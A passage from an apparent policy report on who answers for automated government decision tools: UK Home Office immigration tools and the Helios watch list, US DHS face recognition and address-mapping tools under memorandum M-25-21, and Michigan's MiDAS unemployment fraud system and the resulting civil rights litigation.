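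One complaint, from Privacy International, is that the Home Office never carried out a data protection impact assessment for the EMRT and relied on IPIC's, on the grounds that the two tools work in similar ways. UK law requires a public body to carry out this assessment before it processes data in a way that is likely to create a high risk for people. The assessment is important for accountability because it is one of the few points at which someone has to write down the risks and decide whether to go ahead.

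That reasoning is hard to reconcile with the Home Office's statement to the ICO that IPIC's rules played no part in deciding bail conditions. An ankle tag is a bail condition, and the EMRT's whole purpose is to recommend whether to keep it. IPIC's work also falls under the Immigration Act 1971, while tagging falls under the Immigration Act 2016. An assessment of a tool for ordering casework is unlikely to have covered whether a harm score keeps people on a tag for too long.

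Privacy International wants an enforcement notice banning the Home Office from processing data with either tool or, failing that, requiring it to comply with the law. Computer Weekly reported soon after the filing that the Commissioner was investigating. Privacy International's account of the complaint describes what the ICO could do if it found a breach, but records no ruling. The group estimates that the tools have probably produced recommendations about tens of thousands of people. Those subject to IPIC received no information about its role in their cases, and people wearing tags received incomplete and inconsistent accounts of the EMRT.

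### What counts as meaningful involvement

The complaint relies on Article 22 of the UK's General Data Protection Regulation as it stood in 2025. With a few exceptions, the article gave people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision had legal or similarly significant effects on them. It did not define "solely", so a public body could argue that the rule did not apply to any decision a human had signed.

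The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has since replaced that article and made the test explicit. A decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their behaviour. The UK test therefore depends on what the human contributed, while the American test for high-impact AI is whether the output was a principal basis for the decision.

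Under the ICO's general guidance on AI, which predates the Act, a reviewer must check the software's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it, and must not apply it routinely. The reviewer needs the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and should weigh the available evidence along with factors the software left out.

IPIC has a fair chance of passing. Its officials have the authority to reject a recommendation, can look at the person's file, and must take a separate step before anything happens. The Home Office could also argue that putting a case at the top of a list has no legal effect, so a human makes the significant decision later. But the officials' authority is only nominal if they accept recommendations in seconds because rejecting them takes longer. Logs of how long officials spend on each file and how often they reject recommendations would help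 to show whether this is happening. A blind review of sampled cases, added to the yearly check, would also help, and a similar review could have tested ICE's tool in New York.

Whether IPIC involves profiling is less clear than the ICO's 2024 ruling implies. The ICO accepted that it does not, but the person who had requested the documents maintained that the Home Office itself considered the tool to be profiling with a significant effect. Using a person's associations to set their priority might count as evaluating them, though merely checking whether their appeal has failed hardly does.

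The EMRT is much more likely to fail, at least as Privacy International describes it. A harm score is an automatic evaluation of a person, which is profiling. Wearing a tag for months longer has a significant effect on anyone's life. The quarterly reviewer takes part in the decision to continue tagging, but if the score fixes the minimum period and the reviewer cannot change it, no human is meaningfully involved in setting that period. The Home Office could answer this by showing that an official checks each score, or that reviewers regularly end tagging before the minimum period is over.

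Failing the test now has milder consequences than it did when Privacy International filed its complaint. The old article prohibited solely automated decisions unless an exception applied. The new rules generally allow them, as long as the public body tells people about the decision and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity, and Privacy International says that both tools process such data. The Act also lets a minister make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement, which gives the government some power to define the test applied to its own tools.

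### When the official cannot correct the record

All of these tests depend on a reviewer being able to find out when the data are wrong, and the Home Office's databases give some reason to doubt that. In March 2024, Biometric Update's *UK data watchdog to investigate country’s troubled immigration IT systems* reported that errors in the department's immigration records had affected more than 76,000 people. Some records merged the identities of two or more people, and others showed the wrong name or photograph. The ICO's inquiry covered Atlas, a system that caseworkers use. An official who looks someone up in Atlas to check a recommendation may find the same error that produced the recommendation and mistake it for confirmation.

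Even an official who spots an error may be unable to fix it. This happened at the border after the Home Office introduced a new watch-list system, Helios, on 2 October 2024. A dedicated team had corrected errors in the old system in real time. Helios combines records from several sources, and only the owner of the original data can amend them. Correcting an error at the source should prevent it from coming back, but officers need to be able to reach the owner, and the Home Office had not created a dedicated way for them to do so.

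The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border*, published in November 2026, reports that in the first ten days staff sent 87 correction requests to the old team, which no longer had the power to change the records. The Home Office had also told staff to leave personal information out of their error reports, which made it virtually impossible to identify the record that needed correcting. It later admitted that some staff may not have reported errors because they did not know how.

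The ICO says a temporary reporting system was introduced on 25 October 2025, which would be more than a year after the launch. By March 2026, officers had used it to report more than 6,500 incidents, and the Home Office had removed around 5,000 incorrect records. These figures cover only the errors that somebody noticed and reported. They also show how much border officers had to say about the faults in the data once they had a way to report them.

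The ICO found that the Home Office had breached the requirement to keep data accurate and had failed to put proper technical and organisational measures in place. In its summary, the ICO says that wrong information led to people being detained for additional checks, but in its detailed findings it says that this could have happened. An investigations manager, Joanne Stones, added that the failure could have led to people being refused entry.

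The ICO addressed the reprimand to the Home Office as a whole and imposed no fine. In Mark Bovens's terms, it held the organisation to account. That is understandable, since the ICO's powers apply to organisations, but the most useful person to question is left out. That person is whoever approved the launch of Helios without a working way to correct it. On 26 November 2026, the ICO and the government's culture department announced an independent review of the ICO's own culture, accountability and governance, after a workplace investigation had led to the resignation of the former Commissioner, John Edwards.

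A border officer is answerable for stopping a traveller and may have to justify the stop to a supervisor or a court. Under Helios, an officer who realised that the alert was a mistake might apologise and let the traveller through. But the record would stay on the watch list until its owner corrected it, and could trigger the same alert the next time that person came home.

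## Face recognition and address-finding tools at US Homeland Security

Home Office caseworkers work at a desk with the person's file to hand, but US immigration officers also use software in the street, sometimes moments before they decide whether to detain someone. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), the parent department of Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), has two tools for this work. Mobile Fortify identifies people from their faces, and ELITE maps the likely addresses of people ICE may want to deport.

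Since April 2025, a White House memorandum has required an official to sign for the risks of any high-impact AI that a federal agency uses. In principle, each such system should therefore have at least one named person who accepted its risks.

### How an officer scans a face

The officer photographs someone with a phone, and the Mobile Fortify app sends the picture to the Traveler Verification Service, a face-matching system run by the department's Customs and Border Protection (CBP). If the service finds no match, the officer can photograph the person's fingerprints, and the app searches for them in IDENT, the government's largest store of biometric records. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* summarises the DHS privacy analysis that describes these steps. According to 404 Media's *Inside ICE’s Supercharged Facial Recognition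 App of 200 Million Images*, a match brings up the person's name, date of birth, nationality and immigration number, and whether an immigration judge has ordered their deportation.

People cannot refuse a scan. DHS keeps the pictures and fingerprints for 15 years, even if they match nothing or belong to a US citizen. There have been more than 100,000 scans in the field, according to a lawsuit described in Biometric Update's *ICE’s expanding use of FRT on minors collides with DHS policy*. One alleged scan took place near an Illinois high school, where agents stopped two teenagers on bicycles. One of them said he was 16 and a citizen but had no identification with him. An agent asked a colleague, "Can you do facial?", and the colleague pointed a phone at the boy.

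The technology company NEC supplies the matching software, according to department disclosures reported in Biometric Update's *ICE facial recognition app Mobile Fortify powered by NEC*. The software turns a face into a numerical template and looks for similar stored templates. It can measure only resemblance, so the closest match among 200 million faces may be a stranger, especially if the picture is poor or the person is not in the database.

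The face matching runs on CBP's systems, and ICE says it neither owns nor operates the underlying models. An ICE manager who wanted to raise the similarity threshold for reporting a match would presumably have to ask CBP. The officer using the app can only decide how much to trust the result.

### Two names for one woman

On 30 October 2025, immigration officers detained a woman in Woodburn, Oregon, whom court papers call M-J-M-A-. A CBP official scanned her face with the Mobile Fortify app. The first search returned a "similar person", and the official was not sure whether it was her. A second search returned a different person. Both names were wrong, according to 404 Media's *ICE’s Facial Recognition App Misidentified a Woman. Twice*.

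ICE took her to a detention facility in Tacoma, in neighbouring Washington, the same day and released her within days, after she had gone to court. The judge, Mustafa Kasubhai, noted that the officers had known only that she might match people already in the system, and that they could not have been certain without fingerprinting her. Automation bias does not explain the detention well, because the official doubted the first result and she was detained anyway.

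ICE told lawmakers that a match from the app is a "definitive" determination of someone's immigration status and that officers should trust it over a birth certificate. The privacy group EPIC (2025) and other organisations objected in a letter to DHS's chief privacy officer. They pointed out that CBP, which developed the app, does not treat face matches as definitive and checks identity documents when there is a problem. They also cited a 2023 DHS directive that forbids officers to use a face match as the sole basis for enforcement, and asked whether it was still in force. DHS has said it will neither confirm nor deny law enforcement methods. WIRED later reported that DHS had removed its department-wide limits on face recognition before approving the app.

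Officers who follow ICE's instruction to trust the app over a birth certificate cannot meaningfully review its results. A citizen whom the app misidentifies would have almost no evidence that these officers would accept. If the app returned the wrong person in even 1% of scans, officers would receive 1,000 false identities in 100,000 scans.

### How ELITE finds an address

The software company Palantir developed ELITE (Enhanced Leads Identification & Targeting for Enforcement). *From Records to Raids* (Engelberg-Nolan, Haberman and Brosnan, 2026) pieces together how it works from press reports and testimony. The tool collects addresses from government databases, private data brokers and the open internet. Some reportedly come from the Department of Health and Human Services. It gives each person's current address a confidence score and plots possible targets on a map, where an officer can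 open a dossier on each one.

Officers testified about the tool in M-J-M-A-'s case, and one compared it to Google Maps, according to Biometric Update's *ICE surveillance app comes under scrutiny in Oregon court fight*. The map showed people with an "immigration nexus", which could mean any past contact with the immigration authorities, so the map could include lawful immigrants who had become citizens. An officer also testified that the leads were generally not accurate.

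An inaccurate address can harm people whom the tool never selected. Suppose a score of 80 means that the target has an 80% chance of living at the address. A team that visits 50 such addresses will find somebody else living at about ten of them, and those residents will have no score or dossier. An agent in the Oregon case testified that his team had verbal orders to aim for eight arrests a day, which would give officers a reason not to leave without arresting someone.

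A federal law on computer matching might have offered some protection, because it requires agencies to notify people and let them check the information before acting against them. Engelberg-Nolan and her colleagues could not establish whether ELITE counts as a matching programme under that law. ICE would surely object that a letter asking someone to confirm their address would warn them of the arrest. A compromise would be to check a sample of addresses after each operation and publish how many were right.

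### A signature for the risk

The White House rule is memorandum M-25-21, the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It classes AI as high-impact if the output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety. AI can meet this definition whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an American agency cannot rely on the Home Office's usual answer that an official makes the final choice.

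The memorandum also lists purposes for which agencies must presume that AI is high-impact. In law enforcement, these include face matching, tracking people's location, assessing the risk that individuals pose, and decisions about bail or detention before trial. The list also covers risk assessments of foreign nationals and the detection of benefit fraud. But the memorandum does not treat software as AI if it only follows rules that humans have defined, so it may not apply at all to a points formula like the one in ICE's detention tool.

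Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test it and write an impact assessment. If the agency has no access to a supplier's code, it must test the tool from outside, such as by submitting queries and studying the results. The assessment covers the tool's purpose and expected benefits, the quality of its data, its likely effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and the schedule for reassessing it. A reviewer from the same agency who had no part in developing the tool then looks for gaps. The agency must pass any comments to the official who decides whether to accept the risk. An official who accepts it must sign the assessment.

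This makes it harder for the signatory to plead ignorance, one of the excuses in Dennis Thompson's test, because the reviewer's concerns must reach them by the time they decide. The memorandum encourages agencies to choose a signatory at the lowest appropriate level who is accountable for what the tool is meant to achieve. That official is likely to understand the tool and may be able to withdraw it. But they may also have arrest targets to meet, and a junior signatory may find it hard to refuse something the agency's leaders want.

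Once the tool is in use, the agency must monitor it, train its operators and, where practicable, build in a fail-safe. It must also offer a timely human review and a chance to appeal, though only "when appropriate". For someone in M-J-M-A-'s position, a timely review would have to happen within hours, before the transfer to another state.

Each agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive any of these safeguards if following them would increase the overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must justify the waiver in writing, report it to the budget office within 30 days and certify it again every year. Because the officer cannot delegate the decision, each waiver can be traced to one identifiable post, whereas an agency can choose almost anyone to accept a risk. The memorandum gives the public no rights, so a person harmed by a tool cannot sue simply because a required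 signature is missing.

### How a tool avoids the signature

The easiest way for an agency to avoid the impact assessment, independent review and risk acceptance is to decide that the tool is not high-impact. If the tool's use is on the list of uses presumed to be high-impact, an official must send the chief AI officer a written explanation, and the agency must normally publish a summary of it.

DHS used this exemption heavily in the AI inventory it published in January 2026. According to FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026), the department listed 51 active uses as high-impact, 108 as not high-impact, and 46 as presumed high-impact but determined not to be. It therefore exempted almost half of the 97 uses it had classed or presumed as high-impact. ELITE was among those exempted. DHS said the tool produced only "normalized address data" (addresses in a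 standard format), which did not serve as a principal basis for significant decisions.

Mobile Fortify shows that an agency can also start using a tool before signing the required impact assessment. DHS accepted that the app was high-impact, but its officers had been using it since May 2025. By January 2026, three months after the scans in Woodburn, ICE had still not finished the assessment, developed monitoring, established a fail-safe or created an appeal process. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to document their safeguards, but the memorandum also calls for the assessment before deployment, and the app went into use after the memorandum came out.

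DHS can also leave a tool off the public list. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that an inspector general found DHS had initially left 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system, out of its mandatory reporting. In June 2026 a group of advocacy organisations claimed that more than 60 uses remained on an internal inventory, according to Biometric Update's *ICE biometrics underpin broader surveillance network, report argues*.

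Even when an official signs, the public may never learn who it was, because the memorandum does not require agencies to publish the assessment or the signatory's name. News reports on the department's 2026 inventories identify NEC, Palantir, Microsoft and OpenAI as suppliers of its technology, but none identifies an official who accepted a risk. An inspector general or a congressional committee could presumably demand the name, but M-J-M-A- had no obvious way to look it up.

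### Is a map "a principal basis" for a stop?

DHS has a reasonable argument that ELITE's output is not a principal basis for an arrest. Police have always looked up addresses, and a telephone directory would not normally be called the basis for an arrest. Between finding an address on the map and arresting someone, officers may watch a building, check number plates, compare faces and ask questions, and any of these can give them a reason to stop someone or to leave. Under the memorandum, AI can form part of a sensitive process without its output being a principal basis for the result. If every search tool needed a full assessment, reviewers would have less time for the dangerous ones. Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, told FedScoop that the definition sets "a pretty high definitional bar".

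The argument against DHS is that the definition requires only "a" principal basis. A stop can have several, so the officer's other reasons do not settle whether the tool is high-impact. The definition also covers actions, such as sending an armed team to an apartment complex, as well as decisions. *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance* (Froude, 2026) gives the example of surveillance towers that alert border agents when they detect a person. DHS says these towers are not high-impact either, because they merely report that something is there. But agents cannot watch the whole border, so the alerts determine where they go.

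Froude also argues that people cannot act independently of an output once they have seen it. This is probably true to some degree, but by that standard almost any search result would be a principal basis for whatever its reader did next, and the word "principal" would exclude almost nothing.

A better test is whether the officers would have had a reason to act without the output. In Woodburn, the team went to an apartment complex, which one officer called "target rich", because of "intelligence" from ICE's Portland office. The officers ran number plates and, before confirming who was driving, followed a white van whose registered owner was on a target list. If the intelligence came from ELITE, the map was a principal basis for their being there. The plate check was a more direct basis for following the van, and the map alone would not have been enough. ELITE might therefore meet the definition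 for the choice of place but not for the final arrest.

DHS assessed ELITE only in its narrowest role, as a source of tidy addresses. But the tool's confidence score also helps officers decide which door to knock on, and its map can show them which neighbourhood to visit. To defend the exemption, DHS would need to explain why neither feature has a significant effect on the people who live there. It could support its case with records of how often officers visited a place ELITE had suggested and left without stopping anyone.

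### What DHS changed in July

DHS published an updated inventory in July 2026, more than three months after the April deadline. By then it had filled in most of the missing safeguards for high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). The memorandum required agencies to stop any high-impact use that did not comply by 3 April, and it is unclear what happened to these tools between that date and the July update.

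Some of the other changes made it harder to hold anyone to account. CBP downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers to "presumed high-impact but determined not", gave no reason and deleted its earlier description of the safeguards. ICE moved its number plate reader back to pilot status without explanation, although the tool had been operational since September 2025, and removed every entry about its safeguards. The memorandum exempts pilots from the minimum safeguards if they are small, short and certified by the chief AI officer.

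In the update, DHS also improved some entries by giving a reason for downgrading a visa database, raising an airport screening tool to high-impact and describing the risks of a translation tool that ICE uses in immigration interviews. But ICE had been using that tool for a year, even though the January inventory had listed it as not yet deployed. Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) conclude in *DHS's AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that DHS and ICE have not met even the minimal transparency standards that the Trump administration set.

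ICE also retired the Hurricane Score, which it had used since February 2019 for people waiting at home for their immigration cases. The tool rated each person's risk of absconding from one to five, with five the highest. DHS had classed it as high-impact. Wirtschafter guessed that it had not helped ICE as intended. Retiring the tool does not oblige anyone to explain the scores it gave over seven years or to say what happened to the people who were rated five.

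### From one agent's entry to a border stop

The signature in M-25-21 concerns AI, but an ordinary database can spread one official's judgement just as widely. In January 2026, Maine residents watched and filmed immigration arrests during an ICE operation. An agent told one of them, Colleen Fagan, that "we have a nice little database" and that she was now considered a domestic terrorist, according to Mother Jones' *DHS waited until it was sued to remind ICE agents* (2026). Fagan and another observer, Elinor Hilton, sued in February. DHS denied that such a database existed, and its lawyer told the court in March that a search had found no records on either woman.

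That answer was narrower than it sounded. An agent identified in court papers as J.C. had created records on eight other people in Investigative Case Management, a system Palantir built for ICE's investigators. One was Carlyn Williams, whose car was near an arrest that her spouse, Polyxenia Pantos, had filmed. J.C. also phoned Williams and warned that people who did such things might end up on a domestic terrorism watchlist.

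Investigative Case Management continually sends records to CBP, which uses them to screen travellers. In March 2026, border officers singled out Williams and Pantos for extra screening as they returned from Canada. According to Biometric Update's *ICE observer lawsuit shows how Palantir records can feed border screening, analytics* (2026), the government acknowledged in September that J.C.'s entry had led to the stop. The officers, like their British counterparts using Helios, were therefore acting on a record somebody else had made. It is not known exactly which flag they saw.

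The government says J.C. recorded people who might threaten law enforcement, so that officers who met them again would have the information. A DHS spokesperson called the case "meritless", according to Engadget's *ICE is reportedly using a Palantir database to compile dossiers on protestors*. The department also says that J.C. put nobody on a terrorism watchlist and that misconduct by one agent would not reflect its policy, according to the Israeli news report *האח הגדול של טראמפ* (ynet).

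Unusually, the person whose act caused the harm can be identified here, though only by initials. At first, this helped the department more than the observers. Government lawyers told the court that the case concerned a few officers who had gone against policy, and the judge refused emergency relief because he could not tell whether there was a wider practice. Protect Democracy's *Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction and Incorporated Memorandum of Law* (2026) now argues that there was. It cites a department witness who testified that agents who led observers to their homes were acting within the scope of their jobs, and it says that the agents received no relevant training and no discipline.

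The plaintiffs want DHS to archive Williams's records and stop using information about them. That may not undo the entry, because ICE is moving its case files to a new Palantir platform that can also generate links between people, vehicles and addresses. ICE has not explained in its public privacy documents whether correcting a record would also correct the links drawn from it. The Portland Press Herald, a local newspaper, is seeking more openness in the case, according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press' *Portland Press Herald fights for transparency in lawsuit challenging federal immigration surveillance* (2026).

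### The courts and Congress

The most searching public questions about ELITE so far have come from M-J-M-A-'s case. The day after her arrest, Judge Kasubhai ordered the officers involved, and anyone else who knew why ICE had detained her, to testify in person or face sanctions. The order made the court a forum in Mark Bovens's sense, but it did not cover whoever had decided that ELITE was not high-impact.

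In February 2026, Kasubhai barred ICE from making immigration arrests in Oregon without a warrant unless the arresting agent first has probable cause to believe that the particular person is likely to escape before a warrant can be obtained. ICE must also report on such arrests every 30 days, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The order does not forbid either tool, but it requires the agent to judge how likely the particular person is to escape, and neither tool can make that judgement for the agent.

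On 2 November 2026, Kasubhai found that the defendants, including ICE, had "consistently failed to follow" the injunction, according to the court record in Habeas Dockets' *M-J-M-A v. Wamsley*. The government has appealed against the injunction and the decision to let the case proceed as a class action. The plaintiffs want the appeals court to dismiss the class-action appeal because the government did not ask for the required permission, according to Public Citizen's *Cruz Gamez v. Lyons*.

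Illinois and Chicago filed a lawsuit challenging Mobile Fortify on 12 January 2026. They argue that Congress approved the system for checking travellers at the border and that DHS has no legal authority to use it on city streets, according to Biometric Update's *Lawsuit casts new light on ICE, CBP’s expanding biometric, visual surveillance dragnet*.

Nine Democratic senators urged ICE in a September 2025 letter to stop using the app. The Immigration Policy Tracking Project's timeline, which runs to June 2026, lists their letter but no new law restricting the app. It also lists a plan to give what is probably the same app to local police who help with immigration enforcement. More than 1,000 police agencies could receive it, and it is unclear how anyone would challenge a wrong match made by one of their officers.

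## Michigan's automated fraud findings and the lawsuits against officials and contractors

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), the software used by the state's Unemployment Insurance Agency, could issue a fraud accusation, enter a finding against the person, set a penalty and start collecting it without a decision by anyone at the agency. Often no official had made the final decision, whereas immigration agencies in Britain and the United States can usually identify one who did.

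The agency badly needed money. It owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*. The state's auditor had also found that the agency might have overlooked millions of dollars in overpayments and had not collected fraud penalties for more than three years.

### From a mismatch to a seized tax refund

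MiDAS followed "logic trees", chains of if-then rules that the agency supplied. Judge David Lawson of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in his December 2020 *Opinion and Order Denying Motions by FAST Enterprises LLC and CSG Government*.

A case began when a former employer objected to a claim or when MiDAS found a mismatch between someone's benefits and their wages. Employers reported wages as a total for each quarter, so MiDAS spread the total evenly over 13 weeks. Judge Alice Batchelder explained the flaw in her dissent in *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), decided by the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Michigan. If a woman drew benefits in January and earned $1,300 in a new job in March, MiDAS would assume she had earned $100 in every week of the quarter, so she would seem to have hidden wages in January. Australia's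 Robodebt scheme relied on similar averaging.

The software then sent the person a questionnaire. It first asked whether they had intentionally given false information, but MiDAS ignored the answer "no". It then asked why they believed they were entitled to benefits. None of the eight answers offered was that they had met the conditions. Three, including "I needed the money", led to a finding of fraud. Four, such as not understanding how to report earnings, led to a demand for repayment without a fraud finding. Only "Other" took the case out of the automatic process.

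People who did not reply within 10 days, or 14 if they received letters on paper, also got a fraud finding. The US Department of Labor later concluded that most of the automatic findings came from this rule. Fraud requires an intention to deceive, which MiDAS had no way of determining.

The person had 30 days to appeal. After that the agency could demand repayment of the benefits, a penalty of up to four times their value, and interest of 1% a month. Most states charged a penalty of 10% to 15%. If the person did not pay, MiDAS had their federal and state tax refunds intercepted, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

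Kristen Mendyk, one of the people who later sued, had received benefits from July 2011 to March 2012, and an employer had objected. On 4 November 2013, the agency mailed a questionnaire to her old address, and she did not answer. An employee had opened three fraud cases against her, but the log has the word "batch" beside the decisions, which means the software made them. It moved the cases from pending to closed within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. The first finding went out the same day as the questionnaire, so it presumably rested on her failure to answer an earlier questionnaire in 2012.

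In February 2014 the agency billed her $32,748, including $9,355 for benefits and $22,702 in penalties. It took $5,983.71 from her tax refunds and wages over the next two and a half years. The agency's witness reviewed her file for the lawsuit and said an examiner had made the findings, but the witness did not address the "batch" entries.

Mendyk was partly at fault. She admitted reporting the wrong wages, though she said it was a mistake, and she was responsible for keeping her address up to date. The records suggest that she checked her online account regularly from January 2014. In 2017 she settled with the agency, admitting fraud and agreeing to pay $6,793.70. She may well have owed the agency money, but it had fined her more than twice the disputed benefits before anyone considered whether she meant to deceive it.

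### What the 93% figure covers

News reports often state that MiDAS wrongly accused about 40,000 people and was wrong 93% of the time. Both figures need some qualification.

The 93% figure comes from a state review of cases that the software had decided alone. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the state overturned the fraud finding in 20,965 of 22,427 such cases. The figure excludes cases in which staff had some involvement, which the agency had not finished reviewing.

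The figure of 40,000 seems to have started as the number of people under review. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (May 2017) referred to roughly 50,000 cases involving about 40,000 people, but did not say that all of those people were innocent.

The Michigan Talent Investment Agency published the final results that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). They cover every unappealed fraud finding from the period.

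| Cases reviewed | Number | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Decided by the software alone, first review | 22,427 | 93% |
| Decided by the software alone, final review | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the software, then sent to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The final review therefore reversed about 44,000 of 62,784 findings, or 70%. Including appeals, there were about 67,700 cases for 49,910 people, an average of 1.36 per person. If the reversals were spread evenly, they would have cleared about 32,000 people, so an estimate of 40,000 people is probably somewhat too high.

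A person whose fraud finding was reversed could still owe money. In most of the reversed cases, the agency still believed it had overpaid the person but no longer believed the person had intended to commit fraud. In others, averaging had assigned wages to weeks in which the person had not earned them.

Even when an investigator was involved, the agency later withdrew 44% of its fraud findings, the figure that matters most for human accountability. The rate was much higher without an investigator, though the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways. One likely reason the agency withdrew so many findings despite an investigator's involvement is that staff could decide cases with the same logic trees as the software. An employee who has to treat an unanswered letter as fraud will make the same mistake as a program with that rule.

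### What each company did

Three companies became defendants, including FAST Enterprises, which built most of the system. FAST signed a contract in August 2011 to adapt its existing tax software, train the agency's staff and develop templates for the letters. The agency supplied the logic trees and had the final say over them. Witnesses disagreed about who had written the questionnaire. One agency manager testified that FAST employees sat on the team that drafted the forms, while another said that no contractor helped word them.

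CSG Government Solutions, a Chicago consulting firm, helped the agency write its request for bids and then managed the project on site. The request called for a system that could decide every type of issue "without staff intervention". CSG also recommended averaging wages when neither the employer nor the claimant supplied credible figures. It urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because they thought the penalties were too harsh.

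Some of CSG's advice would have protected people. It recommended telling claimants how much they might owe and that the questionnaire concerned fraud, and having MiDAS only recommend decisions for an examiner to review. The agency followed neither suggestion. Even under CSG's proposal, an examiner who disagreed with the software would have needed a manager's approval, so agreeing would have been easier than disagreeing, as with the detention tool in New York and the Home Office's IPIC.

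The plaintiffs also sued SAS Institute, an analytics company, but it was no longer among the active defendants by the end of 2020.

Clayton Tierney led the project at the agency. Steve Arwood directed the agency while it developed MiDAS, and Sharon Moffett-Massey took over in April 2014, six months after the launch. Her name appeared on the questionnaires and fraud notices under the words "authorized by". Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who headed the policy group, testified that he had repeatedly advised against using logic trees to find fraud and that nobody had listened.

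Moffett-Massey came closest to being a named official accountable for MiDAS. She had the power to change the forms and switch off the automatic decisions, and she did the latter in August 2015 after staff told her the system was finding fraud too often. A month later, she was still arguing to the Department of Labor that federal rules did not prohibit automatic decisions.

### The case against the officials and companies

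In March 2017, Patti Jo Cahoo, Mendyk and others sued the three companies and nineteen members of the agency's staff in federal court. They used section 1983, a civil rights law that lets people sue any "person" who uses state authority to violate their constitutional rights. A state agency is not a "person" under this law, so the plaintiffs could not use it to claim damages from the agency. They had to show that particular officials or companies were responsible.

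That requirement led to the early dismissal of some of the most important defendants. In 2018, Lawson let the case proceed but dismissed the claims against Tierney, because the complaint contained nothing specific about him beyond his job as project manager. Lawson later wrote that Tierney appeared to have had more responsibility for the project than anyone else at the agency.

In January 2019, the Sixth Circuit reduced *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Analytics Inc* to one claim, that the defendants had taken people's property without due process. In American law, due process normally requires the government to give people notice and a chance to be heard first. The officials had argued that no earlier case dealt with a system like MiDAS. The court replied that "MiDAS did not create itself" and that using new technology did not excuse them.

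The court also relied on the 93% error rate, which the plaintiffs later struggled to prove. The state never gave them the audit report that they believed contained the figure, and their lawyer admitted taking it from news articles.

In December 2020, Lawson ruled that the plaintiffs had standing, meaning that they had suffered an injury they could trace to the defendants. The next day he refused to let them represent everyone MiDAS had accused, reasoning that each person's case depended on which notices they had received. His refusal narrowed a lawsuit about tens of thousands of people to the claims of the five plaintiffs.

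### When a company acts as the state

Under section 1983, a court has to decide whether a company's conduct can fairly count as the state's own. Selling software to the state does not by itself meet this test. One way to meet it is to show that the company and public officials acted together to cause the harm. FAST and CSG denied that they were state actors in this sense and blamed the agency for everything that had happened.

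Lawson rejected this defence in *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* (2021), a ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan on whether there was enough evidence for a trial. He asked whether the harm would have happened without each company, and whether the company could have foreseen it. The agency could not have developed MiDAS without CSG's research and management, and CSG could have foreseen that the agency would follow the advice of the expert it had hired. FAST had less influence over policy, but it had built the system and promised that it would comply with the law.

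In his earlier ruling on standing, Lawson had distinguished between advising and taking part. CSG's advice alone might not have connected it to the injuries, because the agency was free to ignore that advice. But CSG had also supervised the project and monitored the system's performance, which should have alerted it to the problems.

FAST argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith. Lawson answered that this defence protects a company that relies on a law a court later strikes down, not one that simply did what its customer asked. Michigan law already required the agency to "designate representatives" to examine claims and establish the facts, and a company that read the statute could have seen that a program was not a designated representative.

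The companies were in some ways more exposed to liability than the officials who instructed them, because they could not claim the immunity that protects public employees. Lawson left it to a jury to decide whether they were liable. The claims against FAST and CSG were still pending in June 2023, with no jury verdict, and it is unclear how they ended.

### When an official is immune

An official who faces a section 1983 claim has two main protections. The first is that officials are liable only for their own conduct, so a director is not liable merely because a subordinate broke the law. The plaintiff has to show that the director encouraged, approved or knowingly accepted the violation. Lawson therefore dismissed the claims against three managers who had worked on collections, bankruptcies and criminal investigations. One of them, Debra Singleton, ran a unit that collected the debts but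 had no power to stop collection or to question the fraud findings behind them.

The second protection is qualified immunity. An official who violated the Constitution does not have to pay damages unless the right was "clearly established" at the time. In practice, this means earlier court decisions must have made it obvious to any reasonable official that the conduct was unlawful.

By 2021, Moffett-Massey and Geskey were the only officials who were still defendants. Lawson held that a jury should decide whether they were responsible for the questionnaires and notices. He dismissed one of the five plaintiffs, Hyon Pak, who had received an older questionnaire that explained the suspicion of fraud properly.

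The Sixth Circuit reversed the decision about the two officials in June 2023, by two votes to one. Chief Judge Jeffrey Sutton wrote that the evidence had changed the case. In 2019 the court had believed that MiDAS cut off people's benefits without a hearing, which earlier cases clearly prohibited. The evidence now showed that the four remaining plaintiffs were no longer receiving those benefits at the time of the fraud findings. They lost money only months or years later, after notices that gave them 30 days to appeal. No earlier decision had established that this procedure was unlawful.

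Sutton criticized MiDAS, writing that it made no sense to let a computer program decide what a claimant had intended, or to average wages. But he said the court would have ruled the same way if people had carried out every step.

The plaintiffs also complained that letters had gone to old addresses and that generic emails had told people only to check their accounts. Sutton considered this irrelevant to the appeal because nobody had produced evidence linking Moffett-Massey or Geskey to how the agency delivered its notices.

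### The dissent

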